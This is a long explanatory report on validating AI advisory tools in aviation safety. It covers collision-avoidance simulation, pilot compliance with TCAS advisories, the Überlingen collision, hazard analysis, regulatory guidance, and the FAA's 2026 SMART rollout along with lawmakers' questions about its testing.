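Demonstrating this accident rate directly would take about 300 million hours without an accident. Supporting the middle value takes only 29 operators, if every one catches a planted failure. Conflicts the tool fails to flag need a separate chain, which starts with the rate at which the tool misses conflicts and continues with the chance that the operator misses them too.

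The multiplication is exact only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The third value, for example, must be the chance that the barriers fail after the tool has given hazardous advice and the operator has accepted it. Developers are more likely to have averages from separate studies. Suppose that one hour in ten is busy, and that all three values are 11 times as high in busy hours as in quiet ones.

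| | Quiet hours | Busy hours | Average over all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous advice per 1,000 hours | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Chance that the operator follows it | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Chance that later barriers fail | 0.5 in 10,000 | 5.5 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accidents per 100 million hours | 0.1 | 166 | 17 |

The averages match the first table, but the accident rate is 17 times higher, and nearly all the accidents happen in busy hours. Developers can avoid this error by working through the chain separately for each kind of traffic and then adding up the results. To do that, they need trial data from busy traffic and have to know that traffic links the failures.

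### How developers test collision avoidance

The most developed example of this approach is TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses an instruction, known as a resolution advisory. The system projects both aircraft forward in a straight line and compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot waits five seconds and then changes vertical speed at a steady rate. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical space between the aircraft, then the gentlest instruction that leaves enough space.

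Airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, which is too few for developers to compare collision counts with and without the system. Instead, they use an encounter model, which generates realistic pairs of flight paths that pass close together. The US models that preceded the newer ACAS X system drew on nine months of radar tracks from much of the country. One statistical network generates a starting situation, such as two aircraft's heights, speeds and courses. Another moves the aircraft forward step by step, with turns and climbs as likely as they were in the radar data.

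Developers then run millions of these encounters in fast-time simulation, with and without TCAS. They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

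The factor depends heavily on that last condition. If TCAS had no effect in one encounter in ten because nobody responded, and those encounters were otherwise typical, the factor would fall from 62 to about 9. Improving the software would then hardly help, because most of the remaining risk would come from those encounters.

### How often pilots follow the advice

TCAS transmits each resolution advisory to the ground, so researchers can compare the instruction with what the aircraft did. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) analysed 80,955 encounters near large US airports in which TCAS had issued a climb or descend advisory. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories of all types from a year of European radar data and scored them in two ways. *Game theoretic modeling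 of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a stricter study of the Boston area.

| Data | What counted as following the advisory | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Boston area | The vertical speed and promptness that TCAS assumes | 13% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, method A | The required vertical speed after 8 seconds | 38% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, method B | As above, but allowing for reaction time and a normal rate of change | 55% |
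| Londner and Moss | At least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |

The scoring rule makes the biggest difference to opposite responses, the most dangerous kind. Method A put them at 34% and method B at 1%. The controllers' federation, IFATCA, repeated the 34% figure in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* as evidence of an alarming trend. Most of the aircraft concerned were climbing or descending fast when TCAS told them to level off. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute and its pilot responds exactly as TCAS assumes, it will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after 8 seconds. Method A can therefore count a correct response as an opposite one. The airline association, IATA, now recommends method B in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*.

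Even by method B, the better scoring method, pilots had correctly followed only 31% of climb or descend instructions after 8 seconds. Pilots' own reports suggest a much smaller problem. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, described in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, they said they had not followed 15% of advisories. The survey was voluntary and covered five years, so pilots may have forgotten or left out some advisories.

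Ignoring an advisory isn't always a mistake. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet vertically. Many others come when two aircraft approach parallel runways and the crews can see each other's aircraft. Descending pilots in that situation followed TCAS advisories to climb only 7% of the time. Climbing would have meant breaking off the landing.

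A false alarm can still do harm later if it leads pilots to discount the next alert. The European data include about 1,250 initial advisories in nine million flight hours, or about one per 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years, and could easily remember the last one as unnecessary.

There is some evidence that following the advice keeps aircraft further apart. Michalski and Drozdowski found that the average vertical gap in close encounters was 625 feet when pilots followed an instruction to climb and 297 feet when they did not respond. But only two pilots in that comparison followed the instruction.

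Londner and Moss then tested how much the assumed response matters by using their data in a simulation of almost four million encounters. In one version, every pilot had the same 66% chance of following an instruction to climb or descend. In another, the chance depended on the encounter, for example on whether the instruction reversed what the aircraft was already doing. The second version gave a higher collision risk because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where a collision was most likely without TCAS. Using the average hid the same kind of dependence as in the busy-hours example.

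The true risk may be higher still, because the researchers assumed that pilots always followed other types of advisory, such as instructions to level off. These advisories occurred in about 80% of the simulated encounters, weighted by frequency.

Researchers can also use trials with pilots to test remedies. In the experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. A training programme helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Having the aircraft respond automatically increased full compliance overall, but pilots complied for a much smaller share of the time when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Radar records could have shown that pilots were not complying, but not which of these changes would help.

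### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to the German accident investigator BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The controller, who was working alone, told the Tupolev's crew to descend only 43 seconds before the impact, according to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*. TCAS then issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

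In a simple chain model, the controller and TCAS are independent barriers, and the risk is the probability that one fails multiplied by the probability that the other does. At Überlingen, the controller's late instruction also made TCAS ineffective, because it gave the Tupolev's crew a reason to disregard the advisory. The simulations had assumed that pilots would follow advisories, which was much less likely when a controller was issuing the opposite instruction.

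FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators found the international procedures ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. According to the German broadcaster DW, European officials said pilots had to follow TCAS, while Russian officials said pilots should weigh the instructions from both TCAS and the controller and decide for themselves.

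Other crews had also followed a controller instead of TCAS, as the Tupolev's did. EUROCONTROL's *Follow the RA!* (2002) describes a Boeing 737 whose pilot kept descending on a controller's instruction after a TCAS advisory to climb. The aircraft passed less than a mile from another as their altitudes crossed. A correct response would have separated them vertically by 600 feet. The aviation journalist Learmount reports a later case in which a Boeing 767 pilot ignored a TCAS advisory to descend and followed the controller. Procedures now give TCAS priority, and controllers must stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they know it is responding to an advisory.

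An AI tool in the control room could make such a conflict more likely. If it advises a descent at the last moment and a busy controller passes the advice on, the crew may again hear opposite instructions from the controller and TCAS. Developers should run the tool and TCAS together in simulation, and should not count TCAS as a separate barrier where the tool's advice could contradict it.

TCAS also does not issue resolution advisories at low altitude, so the chain should include no credit for it in a conflict just above the runway.

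### How the method served ACAS X

TCAS relies on a large set of hand-written rules, and a small change to one of them can affect safety and false alarms in ways that are hard to predict. For ACAS X, developers assigned a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. To find the best action, a computer works backwards from the moment of collision and calculates the expected penalty for each possible instruction in each situation. The calculation allows for uncertainty about the other aircraft's movements and for differences in how quickly pilots respond. The computer stores the results in a table, which the aircraft's equipment looks up in flight.

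The response model therefore affects the advice as well as the safety estimate. Londner and Moss give the example of a system that chooses "descend" because it looks safer under the standard model, when pilots would have been more likely to follow "climb".

Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning in which developers alternately simulated and adjusted the system. They also used a program that searches for the system's most likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used this kind of search to compare ACAS X with TCAS. In those experiments, only the pilots' intended flying varied at random. The sensors and the pilots' responses to advisories followed fixed rules, so the search could not find failures that depend on an unusual sensor error or an unusually slow pilot.

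The team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests of ACAS Xa, the airliner version. The tests gave engineers data to check and correct the simulations, along with pilots' opinions of the alerts. They were not meant to measure safety, which would have required far more encounters. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the US for nine months. Even after all the simulation, these flights showed that developers still needed to change the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft.

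### Why open-ended advice is harder to test

The version of ACAS X for airliners uses five variables to describe an encounter: the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. It chooses from a short list of instructions, and the outcome is clear within about a minute, so researchers can simulate most of the situations that matter. After compressing the ACAS X tables into neural networks, they could also use formal methods to check particular properties, such as whether the network always advises a climb when another aircraft is below.

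Advice on resolving conflicts involves many more choices. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* notes that controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees and may have 20 levels to choose from. That makes 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and about 2 million for two, before counting speed changes. A conflict tool could still have an encounter model, though the model would have to cover whole sectors and perhaps the next 20 minutes.

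The method fits least well when an assistant can answer any question. There is no equivalent of a radar archive for the questions pilots will ask about a diversion, and there may be no agreed right answer to compare with the crew's choice. Testing the parts separately does not solve this. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) points out that the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong does not show how its errors affect a pilot or controller in a critical moment. A misheard runway number, for example, may cause harm that a misheard "please" does not.

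Garib and colleagues built a simulator for testing such assistants as a whole, with radio, cameras and traffic data. In early tests with two aircraft using the same runway, their assistant took an average of 7.7 seconds to give its first warning, and speech recognition alone took about 5.9 seconds. An aircraft on approach at 150 knots covers about a third of a nautical mile in 7.7 seconds. Experts have to write most of the scenarios because records of real failures are scarce. The researchers can measure how the assistant performs in each scenario, but not how often each will occur.

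Developers can reduce the problem by restricting the assistant's outputs. If it can only retrieve approved checklists, for example, researchers can list the possible outputs and estimate how often it picks the wrong one.

### Using hazard analysis to write scenarios

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) can help a team decide which failures to include in a trial. The team takes each step of a task and applies guide words such as "no", "late" or "wrong". A human HAZOP does this for people's actions as well as for equipment. Applying "late" to the step "the controller reads the new landing order" might lead the team to ask what happens if the order changes just after the controller has cleared an aircraft for take-off.

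Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) applied this method and a related one, SHELL, to an assistant that advises tower controllers on the order in which aircraft should use a runway (*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*). SHELL is used to look for problems in procedures, equipment, the environment and people. The team included a designer, an AI developer, a human-factors specialist and people who do the job. They first drew a diagram of what the controller and the assistant do at each moment, then looked for ways the two could fail to coordinate. The table lists three of the problems they identified, with a possible test for each.

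| Problem | Possible scenario | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The link to the display fails, so the order stops updating | Freeze the order while an arriving aircraft speeds up | How long the controller takes to notice |
| Flying-school aircraft appear unannounced and are missing from the order | Add two of them at a busy moment | Whether the controller leaves room for them |
| The order changes while one controller takes over from another | Change it as the new controller sits down | Whether the new controller knows which aircraft is next |

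Each analysis typically took one to five days plus preparation, which is much less effort than a trial requires. An analysis can also draw on earlier trials. For example, some participants in the first test of the runway assistant missed the arrows that signal a change of order, which is a good reason to test that display again under more pressure.

A HAZOP does not show how often a problem will occur, and the team can list only the problems it thinks of, so developers should also look in live data for problems the team missed.

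### What shadow mode leaves out

Shadow mode is a good way to find such problems because researchers can run it for thousands of hours without taking up controllers' time. They can then check how often the tool gave hazardous advice or missed a conflict. This gives the first link in the chain.

Shadow running does not show how controllers change once they rely on the tool. Suppose shadow running finds that the tool misses 1 conflict in 200, while controllers working without it miss 1 in 500. If these misses were unrelated, both would miss the same conflict only once in 100,000. After launch, though, controllers may search less because the tool usually finds conflicts for them. If they overlook half of the conflicts it fails to flag, controllers and tool together will miss 1 in 400, which is worse than the controllers alone. Shadow running can measure the tool's miss rate, but only a trial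 or experience in service can measure how many of those misses controllers overlook.

There are few published results from this stage for the newest tools. Project Bluebird, the UK research programme behind the agent Mallard, has reported walkthroughs with controllers and initial tests in its simulator, where Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. These results are encouraging, but they come from a stage before shadow mode. Scientific American reports that the tower system Aimee helped to manage ground traffic and clearances during tests at Singapore's Changi airport. The tests show that Aimee can work at a busy airport, but the article gives no figures for missed conflicts or false alerts, so they don't show that it improves safety.

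### Records and stopping rules after launch

Operational records can correct every part of the validation evidence. According to Katz and colleagues, monitoring of TCAS showed where its alerts conflicted with normal traffic patterns, which allowed the ACAS X team to greatly reduce unwanted alerts. Manufacturers have also used such findings. Airbus, for example, offers one function that reduces advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow them correctly.

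An AI advisory tool would need similar monitoring from its first day. A log of its advice and the controllers' responses would be useful, but it would omit conflicts that the tool missed, so reviewers would have to search the radar recordings for those. They should also examine a random sample of accepted advice, because controllers rarely report bad advice that they didn't recognise.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes correcting a single output as it happens from watching for patterns over days or weeks. A controller can correct single outputs but may not notice that a tool's forecasts have become slightly worse since a new type of aircraft entered service. Someone with access to the combined data has to look for this drift, and needs the authority to retrain or withdraw the tool.

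If a provider introduces a tool in stages, as the FAA is doing with SMART, it can use the results of each stage to decide whether to continue. It should set the rule for stopping before it sees any data, because by the time problems appear, managers will have spent money and made promises, and almost any single incident has an explanation that doesn't involve the tool.

Suppose a control centre normally has one late conflict resolution per 400 hours, so it expects five in a first stage of 2,000 hours. It decides to suspend the tool if there are ten or more. If the tool makes no difference, the centre has a 3% chance of suspending it needlessly. The chance of suspension is 54% if the tool doubles the rate and 93% if it triples it. With a stage four times as long and a threshold of 30, the centre would catch a doubling about 95% of the time, but more flights would be exposed to the problem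 before it did.

Severe events need a stricter rule, because waiting for ten of them would be unacceptable. The centre might suspend the tool after a single case of a controller accepting advice that puts two aircraft on a collision course. Reliance on the tool also needs its own limit, such as a maximum share of unflagged conflicts that controllers find late. Without one, the total number of late resolutions could fall while controllers get worse at catching conflicts the tool misses.

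Suspending the tool has to be safe too. If controllers have used it for a year, or the centre has raised how much traffic each of them handles, switching it off on a busy afternoon could cause the kind of event the rule is meant to prevent. The centre should reduce traffic before suspending the tool, and controllers should practise working without it throughout the launch.

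## What regulators ask for, and the launch of SMART in the United States

Aviation regulators set numerical limits for equipment failures, but they rarely tell a developer how many operators to test or how well the operators must do. Usually the developer proposes a trial and the criteria for passing it, and the regulator decides whether both are good enough.

### Equipment in the cockpit

A tool installed in the cockpit of a large aeroplane in Europe has to comply with EASA's certification specification CS 25.1302. Trained crews must be able to use the equipment to do their tasks safely. It must give them clear information in time to act on it, behave predictably and let them intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make in service. The US has a very similar rule.

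SafeTeam's approach assistant would probably have struggled with this rule, because its warning came late and did not name the problem.

Under EASA's guidance on the rule, an applicant can show compliance by comparing the design with one EASA has already approved, by describing or analysing it, or by having crews try it in anything from a mock-up to a real aircraft. EASA expects more evidence if the equipment is new, complex or closely tied to other systems, so an AI adviser would almost certainly need evaluations with crews. The guidance does not specify a number of crews or a passing score.

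Under the rule, an applicant must show that crews can use the equipment safely, but does not have to show that they do better with it than without it. A trial with no baseline could therefore still be useful evidence, such as the trial of DLR's airport-ranking app, in which no crew flew without the app.

Equipment failures get stricter treatment than crew errors. The target of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours comes from a separate rule, CS 25.1309, and its US counterpart. EASA's guidance on that rule treats the probability of crew error as something that cannot yet be usefully quantified. A developer therefore has to calculate how often the hardware will fail, but can rely on qualitative judgement about how often pilots will follow bad advice. A trial with planted failures could at least put an upper limit on how often pilots do so, though CS 25.1302 does not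 specifically require such a trial.

The rule also covers only installed equipment. A diversion tool on a tablet, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, would normally come under the operating rules for electronic flight bags, which make the airline responsible for much of the assessment. Advice on where to land could then get less scrutiny than a new display in the instrument panel, even if the advice influences the crew more.

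### EASA's guidance on machine learning

EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It sorts applications by how the operator and the AI share the work.

| Level | What the AI does | Example from the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the operator take in information | A display that highlights conflicts |
| 1B | Helps the operator decide | A tool that recommends a turn |
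| 2A | Carries out tasks under the operator's direction | An assistant that performs routine actions the controller can override |
| 2B | Works jointly with the operator and shares some authority | An assistant that negotiates a diversion with the crew |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement | Outside the scope of Issue 2 |

The examples are approximate, because a tool's level depends on how operators use it. AWARE's assistant, for instance, would move from Level 1 to Level 2 when the controller switched it from advisory to execution mode.

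More objectives apply at the higher levels. Applicants should work out which outputs need an explanation, and give it at the right moment and with the right amount of detail. At Level 2, they also have to consider how the operator and the AI keep a shared picture of the situation and divide tasks. A developer could use a result like ARTIMATION's to argue for a short explanation or none in urgent conflicts, but would still have to show that operators notice when the advice is wrong.

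For most of this work, the concept paper relies on existing human-factors methods, including those for CS 25.1302. It does not set a minimum number of participants or a maximum miss rate. It expects applicants to decide before launch what they will monitor in service and which values would show that their assumptions no longer hold. This resembles the stopping rule described in the previous section, but again the applicant chooses the thresholds.

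The guidance applies to machine learning, and Issue 2 excludes models that learn by trial and error, such as the one ASTRA uses to suggest changes. It also would not have covered Zhang and colleagues' diversion tool, which used a hand-tuned formula. Operators can rely too much on a tool whether or not it uses machine learning, so developers of conventional tools have just as much reason to test for overreliance.

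In November 2025, EASA proposed turning much of this guidance into formal specifications. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and is meant to align aviation with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to adapt the general text to specific fields, such as aircraft certification and air traffic management. Until EASA adopts final rules, applicants have to agree on the details with it case by case.

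### Maturity gates in European research

The SESAR research programme reviews projects at maturity gates, usually as they reach technology readiness levels 2, 4 and 6. Each project writes a validation plan with objectives and success criteria, runs its exercises and reports the results. Reviewers then judge whether the evidence justifies moving to the next stage.

A project can often reach level 2 with expert judgement, models and small experiments, which is why CODA could rely on four controllers. By level 6, reviewers expect a prototype in a realistic setting, which for a controller tool normally means real-time simulation or shadow mode. Projects have to state their success criteria before the exercise. This is a safeguard, but a project can still choose an easy criterion, such as controllers finding the tool acceptable.

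After a tool passes a gate, a European air traffic provider must still assess the safety of the change before using it, and its regulator may review that assessment. EU rules adopted in 2023 also set requirements for ground equipment by function, with lighter checks for tools that influence aircraft less directly. Equipment that supports separation or collision prevention needs a certificate from EASA, while a flow-management tool generally needs only a statement that it complies with the rules.

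### FAA assurance and the federal AI memorandum

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, recommends starting with lower-risk uses, and warns against treating AI like a person. These principles are meant to guide the development of future assurance methods and include no test that a tool has to pass.

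The FAA's safety risk management process is more concrete. A panel, normally including people who do the job, describes a proposed change, lists its hazards and rates each one by severity and likelihood. A matrix determines which combinations are unacceptable, so in this sense the FAA does fix a pass criterion. But the panel decides what evidence supports the likelihood rating, and that evidence can be a simulation with operators, past data or expert judgement. If the panel finds that a change creates no new hazard, it can record the reasons and end the analysis.

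Federal agencies must also follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes AI in traffic control systems, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). An agency using such AI must test it before deployment, have an impact assessment independently reviewed and train its operators. The memorandum lets the agency set the number of test participants and the pass mark.

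| Rule or guidance | Status | Operators in the loop | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1302 | Binding for installed cockpit equipment | Expected for new or complex designs | Applicant proposes, EASA agrees |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Expected where human-factors objectives apply | Applicant |
| EASA's 2025 proposal | Consultation closed in February 2026 | Includes human factors | Largely applicant, as proposed |
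| SESAR maturity gates | Condition for progress in research | Normal at the later gates | Project, before each exercise |
| FAA AI roadmap | Principles | Not specified | None |
| FAA safety risk management | Binding within the FAA | On the panel, but not necessarily in a trial | Fixed risk matrix, evidence left to the panel |
| M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies | Training required, trial not specified | Agency |

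### What SMART does

The FAA's traffic planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is the clearest recent case of an AI advisory tool entering service. It forecasts where demand will exceed capacity and recommends different departure times or routes, mostly before aircraft leave the ground. Controllers remain responsible for separation, and the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems.

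A SMART recommendation passes through several people before it affects a flight. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the tool's output and forward recommendations to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. SMART would probably be Level 1B on the EASA scale.

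This makes bad advice unlikely to lead directly to a collision. The more plausible danger is that the tool moves 20 flights away from a storm without accounting for other flights avoiding it, which could give one sector more traffic than its controllers can handle. Zhang and colleagues' diversion tool made a similar mistake in the Hamburg scenario.

The chain of reviewers should catch many such errors, but perhaps fewer than its length suggests. If three reviewers worked independently and each caught half of all bad recommendations, one in eight would get through. If the second and third assumed that the first had already checked, close to half could get through. Local managers may also lack the national information needed to recognize an error. A trial for SMART should therefore include the whole chain, not only controllers at radar screens, and plant errors on a simulated day of bad weather.

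### From contract to nationwide use

The FAA awarded the contract, worth $875 million over 12 years, to Air Space Intelligence on 22 June 2026. In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA described SMART as part of a larger new system for the command center and promised initial operations in the fall. SMART went into use around Washington's three main airports on 21 September, 13 weeks after the award.

That is very fast for a new air traffic system, although the developer already had technology to build on. In the FAA's announcement, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, described it as "commercially proven" and already in use at major airlines. Airline experience is relevant to whether the software works reliably and forecasts well, but it is less informative about national flow management, where the FAA has to balance competing airlines' interests and one change can overload a sector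 that no single airline is watching.

Broderick reports in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* that, before the launch, the FAA planned to start with high-level en-route airspace and expand as it validated the process. Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before wider deployment. The FAA announced the expansion to all 22 en-route centers on 10 November, 50 days after the 21 September launch.

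Expanding early can be reasonable if the evaluation's rules allow it. Medical researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the treatment is clearly working, but they set a stricter threshold for this in advance, since good early results may be luck. The FAA has not said publicly whether it had such a rule. Fifty days in autumn also include little of the summer thunderstorm season and almost none of the winter, the seasons when a tool for managing disruption is most needed.

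The expansion also made evaluation harder, because once every center uses the tool, none can serve as a baseline. The FAA could have introduced it to a few centers at a time in random order and compared those that had it with those still waiting. The comparison would have had to include neighbouring centers, because rerouting flights out of one center's airspace sends them into another's. The FAA could still get some of this information by withholding the recommendations on randomly chosen days.

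### What the FAA's figures show

The FAA says that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is between three and four flights a day over 50 days, with total savings of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons.

These savings are plausible, but they must be estimates, because nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route. The figures don't come with an explanation of how the FAA made the comparison. If it used the tool's own forecasts, any error in them would also affect the estimated savings. The average could also hide losses, since it would still be 10 minutes if 150 flights each saved 15 minutes and 30 each lost 15. The total also leaves out any delay to other flights sharing the airspace.

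The figures provide almost no evidence about safety. The FAA did not report how many recommendations staff rejected, how many proved wrong or whether any sector became overloaded. Even if none of the 180 flights had a safety problem, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the problem rate at 3/180, or one in every 60 rerouted flights. The true rate is surely far lower, but the evidence for that comes from the tool's limited role and the existing safeguards rather than from these 180 flights.

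More useful measures would be how often traffic in a sector exceeded its limit, how many flights needed a second change after take-off, and how controllers rated their workload in the sectors that received the extra traffic. All of these can be recorded often enough to compare operations with and without the tool.

### The lawmakers' questions

The first objections came on launch day from Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport. He had been told that controllers had neither helped to design SMART nor been trained on it. He called for the FAA to suspend the system until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests showed that it was safe (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). A conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, later eased some of his worries, according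 to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

Beyer nevertheless joined more than two dozen lawmakers in writing to Bedford and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, on 9 October to ask for a pause and for answers by 19 October. Washington was an especially sensitive choice because a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter near Reagan National had killed 67 people in January 2025.

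A good validation plan would answer many of their questions. They asked whether the FAA had completed a safety risk management document and made a formal In-Service Decision, which authorises operational use. They wanted test results, including performance in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked how much weight staff should give the recommendations, whether staff could override them, and how the FAA would record this. They asked what data the 90-day evaluation would use, how it would measure success and who would judge the results.

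The letter cites research on automation bias and links this bias to overwork among controllers. That concern is reasonable, but it applies first to the planners who read the recommendations, because a controller would normally see only the resulting traffic.

On 13 October, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety risk management, performance measures and deployment strategy. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the lawmakers feared the tool might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate" safety-critical information. Whether hallucination is a realistic risk depends on the type of model. The FAA has publicly described SMART as forecasting from traffic and weather data. Such forecasts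 can be wrong, but not in the way a language model invents an answer. An answer to the lawmakers' question about which models SMART uses would settle this.

A second letter followed on 24 November, two weeks after the nationwide expansion. Its 24 signatories wrote that they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated the system (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They asked what data the FAA had used for validation and how operations would continue if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment. If those reports are true, they also matter for the evaluation, which depends on staff flagging bad recommendations.

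### The replies

Duffy and his department have mostly responded by pointing to the tool's limits. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes Duffy calling SMART essentially "dumb AI" and saying that controllers would always control the airspace. The department added that SMART makes scheduling recommendations for experts to consider and does not actively manage aircraft.

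This is a good response to the fear that software will direct aircraft, but neither it nor the FAA's announcement of 10 November addresses the questions about testing, training and success criteria. A person's authority to reject advice is a safeguard only if they can recognise bad advice in time to reject it.

*Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) describes an interview in which Buckendorf explained how the software works. In the June announcement, he had said it would help make the system safer and more predictable, but gave no test results. The airlines' trade association also welcomed SMART in June and said its members were coordinating closely with the FAA. By September, according to press reports Beyer cited, airlines were privately alarmed at how quickly the FAA was introducing it. They could support the idea and still object to the timetable.

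The controllers' union had spoken favourably of the idea in April. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes its president, Nick Daniels, as saying that people would continue to separate aircraft and that controllers had lacked a system to help manage the airspace before the day begins. He spoke five months before the launch, so he was not assessing the version in service or the training that came with it.

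The deadline for replying to the second letter was 30 November. By early December, no reply had appeared in public, though the FAA may have answered privately. No test report, results from the 90-day evaluation or GAO audit had appeared either.

### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours. The timing raised suspicion about SMART, which the FAA ruled out as the cause. Duffy said that evening that SMART could not have been responsible because it is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft near airports and en route (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

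Officials first blamed the failure on overloaded switches and routers in ageing infrastructure. On 2 December, Duffy told senators that a contractor had misconfigured a router, which sent data round in a loop and overwhelmed the network. He also said that nobody had monitored the network adequately. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that the contractor, L3Harris, disputed a separate claim that it had failed to provide test logs. None of this involves SMART, and there is no good reason to doubt the FAA's finding.

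However, the finding is about the software's connections and does not cover the quality of its advice. The separation that kept SMART from disrupting radar or radio would not stop a poor recommendation from reaching the facilities, because recommendations reach them through people.

### How the public evidence compares

| Matter | What the guidance would ask | What was public by early December 2026 |
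|---|---|---|
| Hazards | A safety risk assessment, possibly short | No assessment |
| Accuracy | Tests before deployment, if the tool is high-impact | No results, including for bad weather or outages |
| Users | Training, if the tool is high-impact | Reports of little or no training or notice, with no detailed public reply |
| Success criteria | Measures and thresholds set before launch | A 90-day period, but no criteria |
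| Benefits | A comparison with current practice | Average savings on 180 flights, method not given |
| Monitoring | A plan for tracking safety in service | No plan |

The gaps in the right-hand column do not show that the FAA skipped these steps, because the agency does much of its safety work internally and seldom publishes risk assessments. It may have tested SMART thoroughly with its own specialists, and a confidential assessment could still be good. But outsiders cannot tell whether the FAA took these steps, and Congress had evidently not seen enough to tell either.

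How much evidence the FAA must produce depends largely on how SMART is classified. If it counts as part of a traffic control system, it is high-impact under M-25-21 and the full set of safeguards applies. The department could argue that a planning tool does not control traffic, and that people make the decisions, with the tool's output as only one input. The lawmakers asked for the written determination in either case. The memorandum also allows some leeway for pilot programs of limited scale and duration. That might have covered SMART's first weeks around Washington, but it would be hard to apply to a tool in use at all 22 centers.

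The tool's limited role is a good reason to require less evidence than for a conflict-resolution tool. Demanding that the FAA demonstrate a collision rate of a few per billion flight hours would be excessive for software that suggests departure times. A proportionate case might consist of a hazard analysis centred on overload, several weeks of shadow mode in varied weather, a simulation that tests the specialists and facility managers with planted errors, and a plan for working without the tool. If the FAA concluded that the risk was low, it could explain why in a short document, and publishing that document would answer many of the lawmakers' questions.
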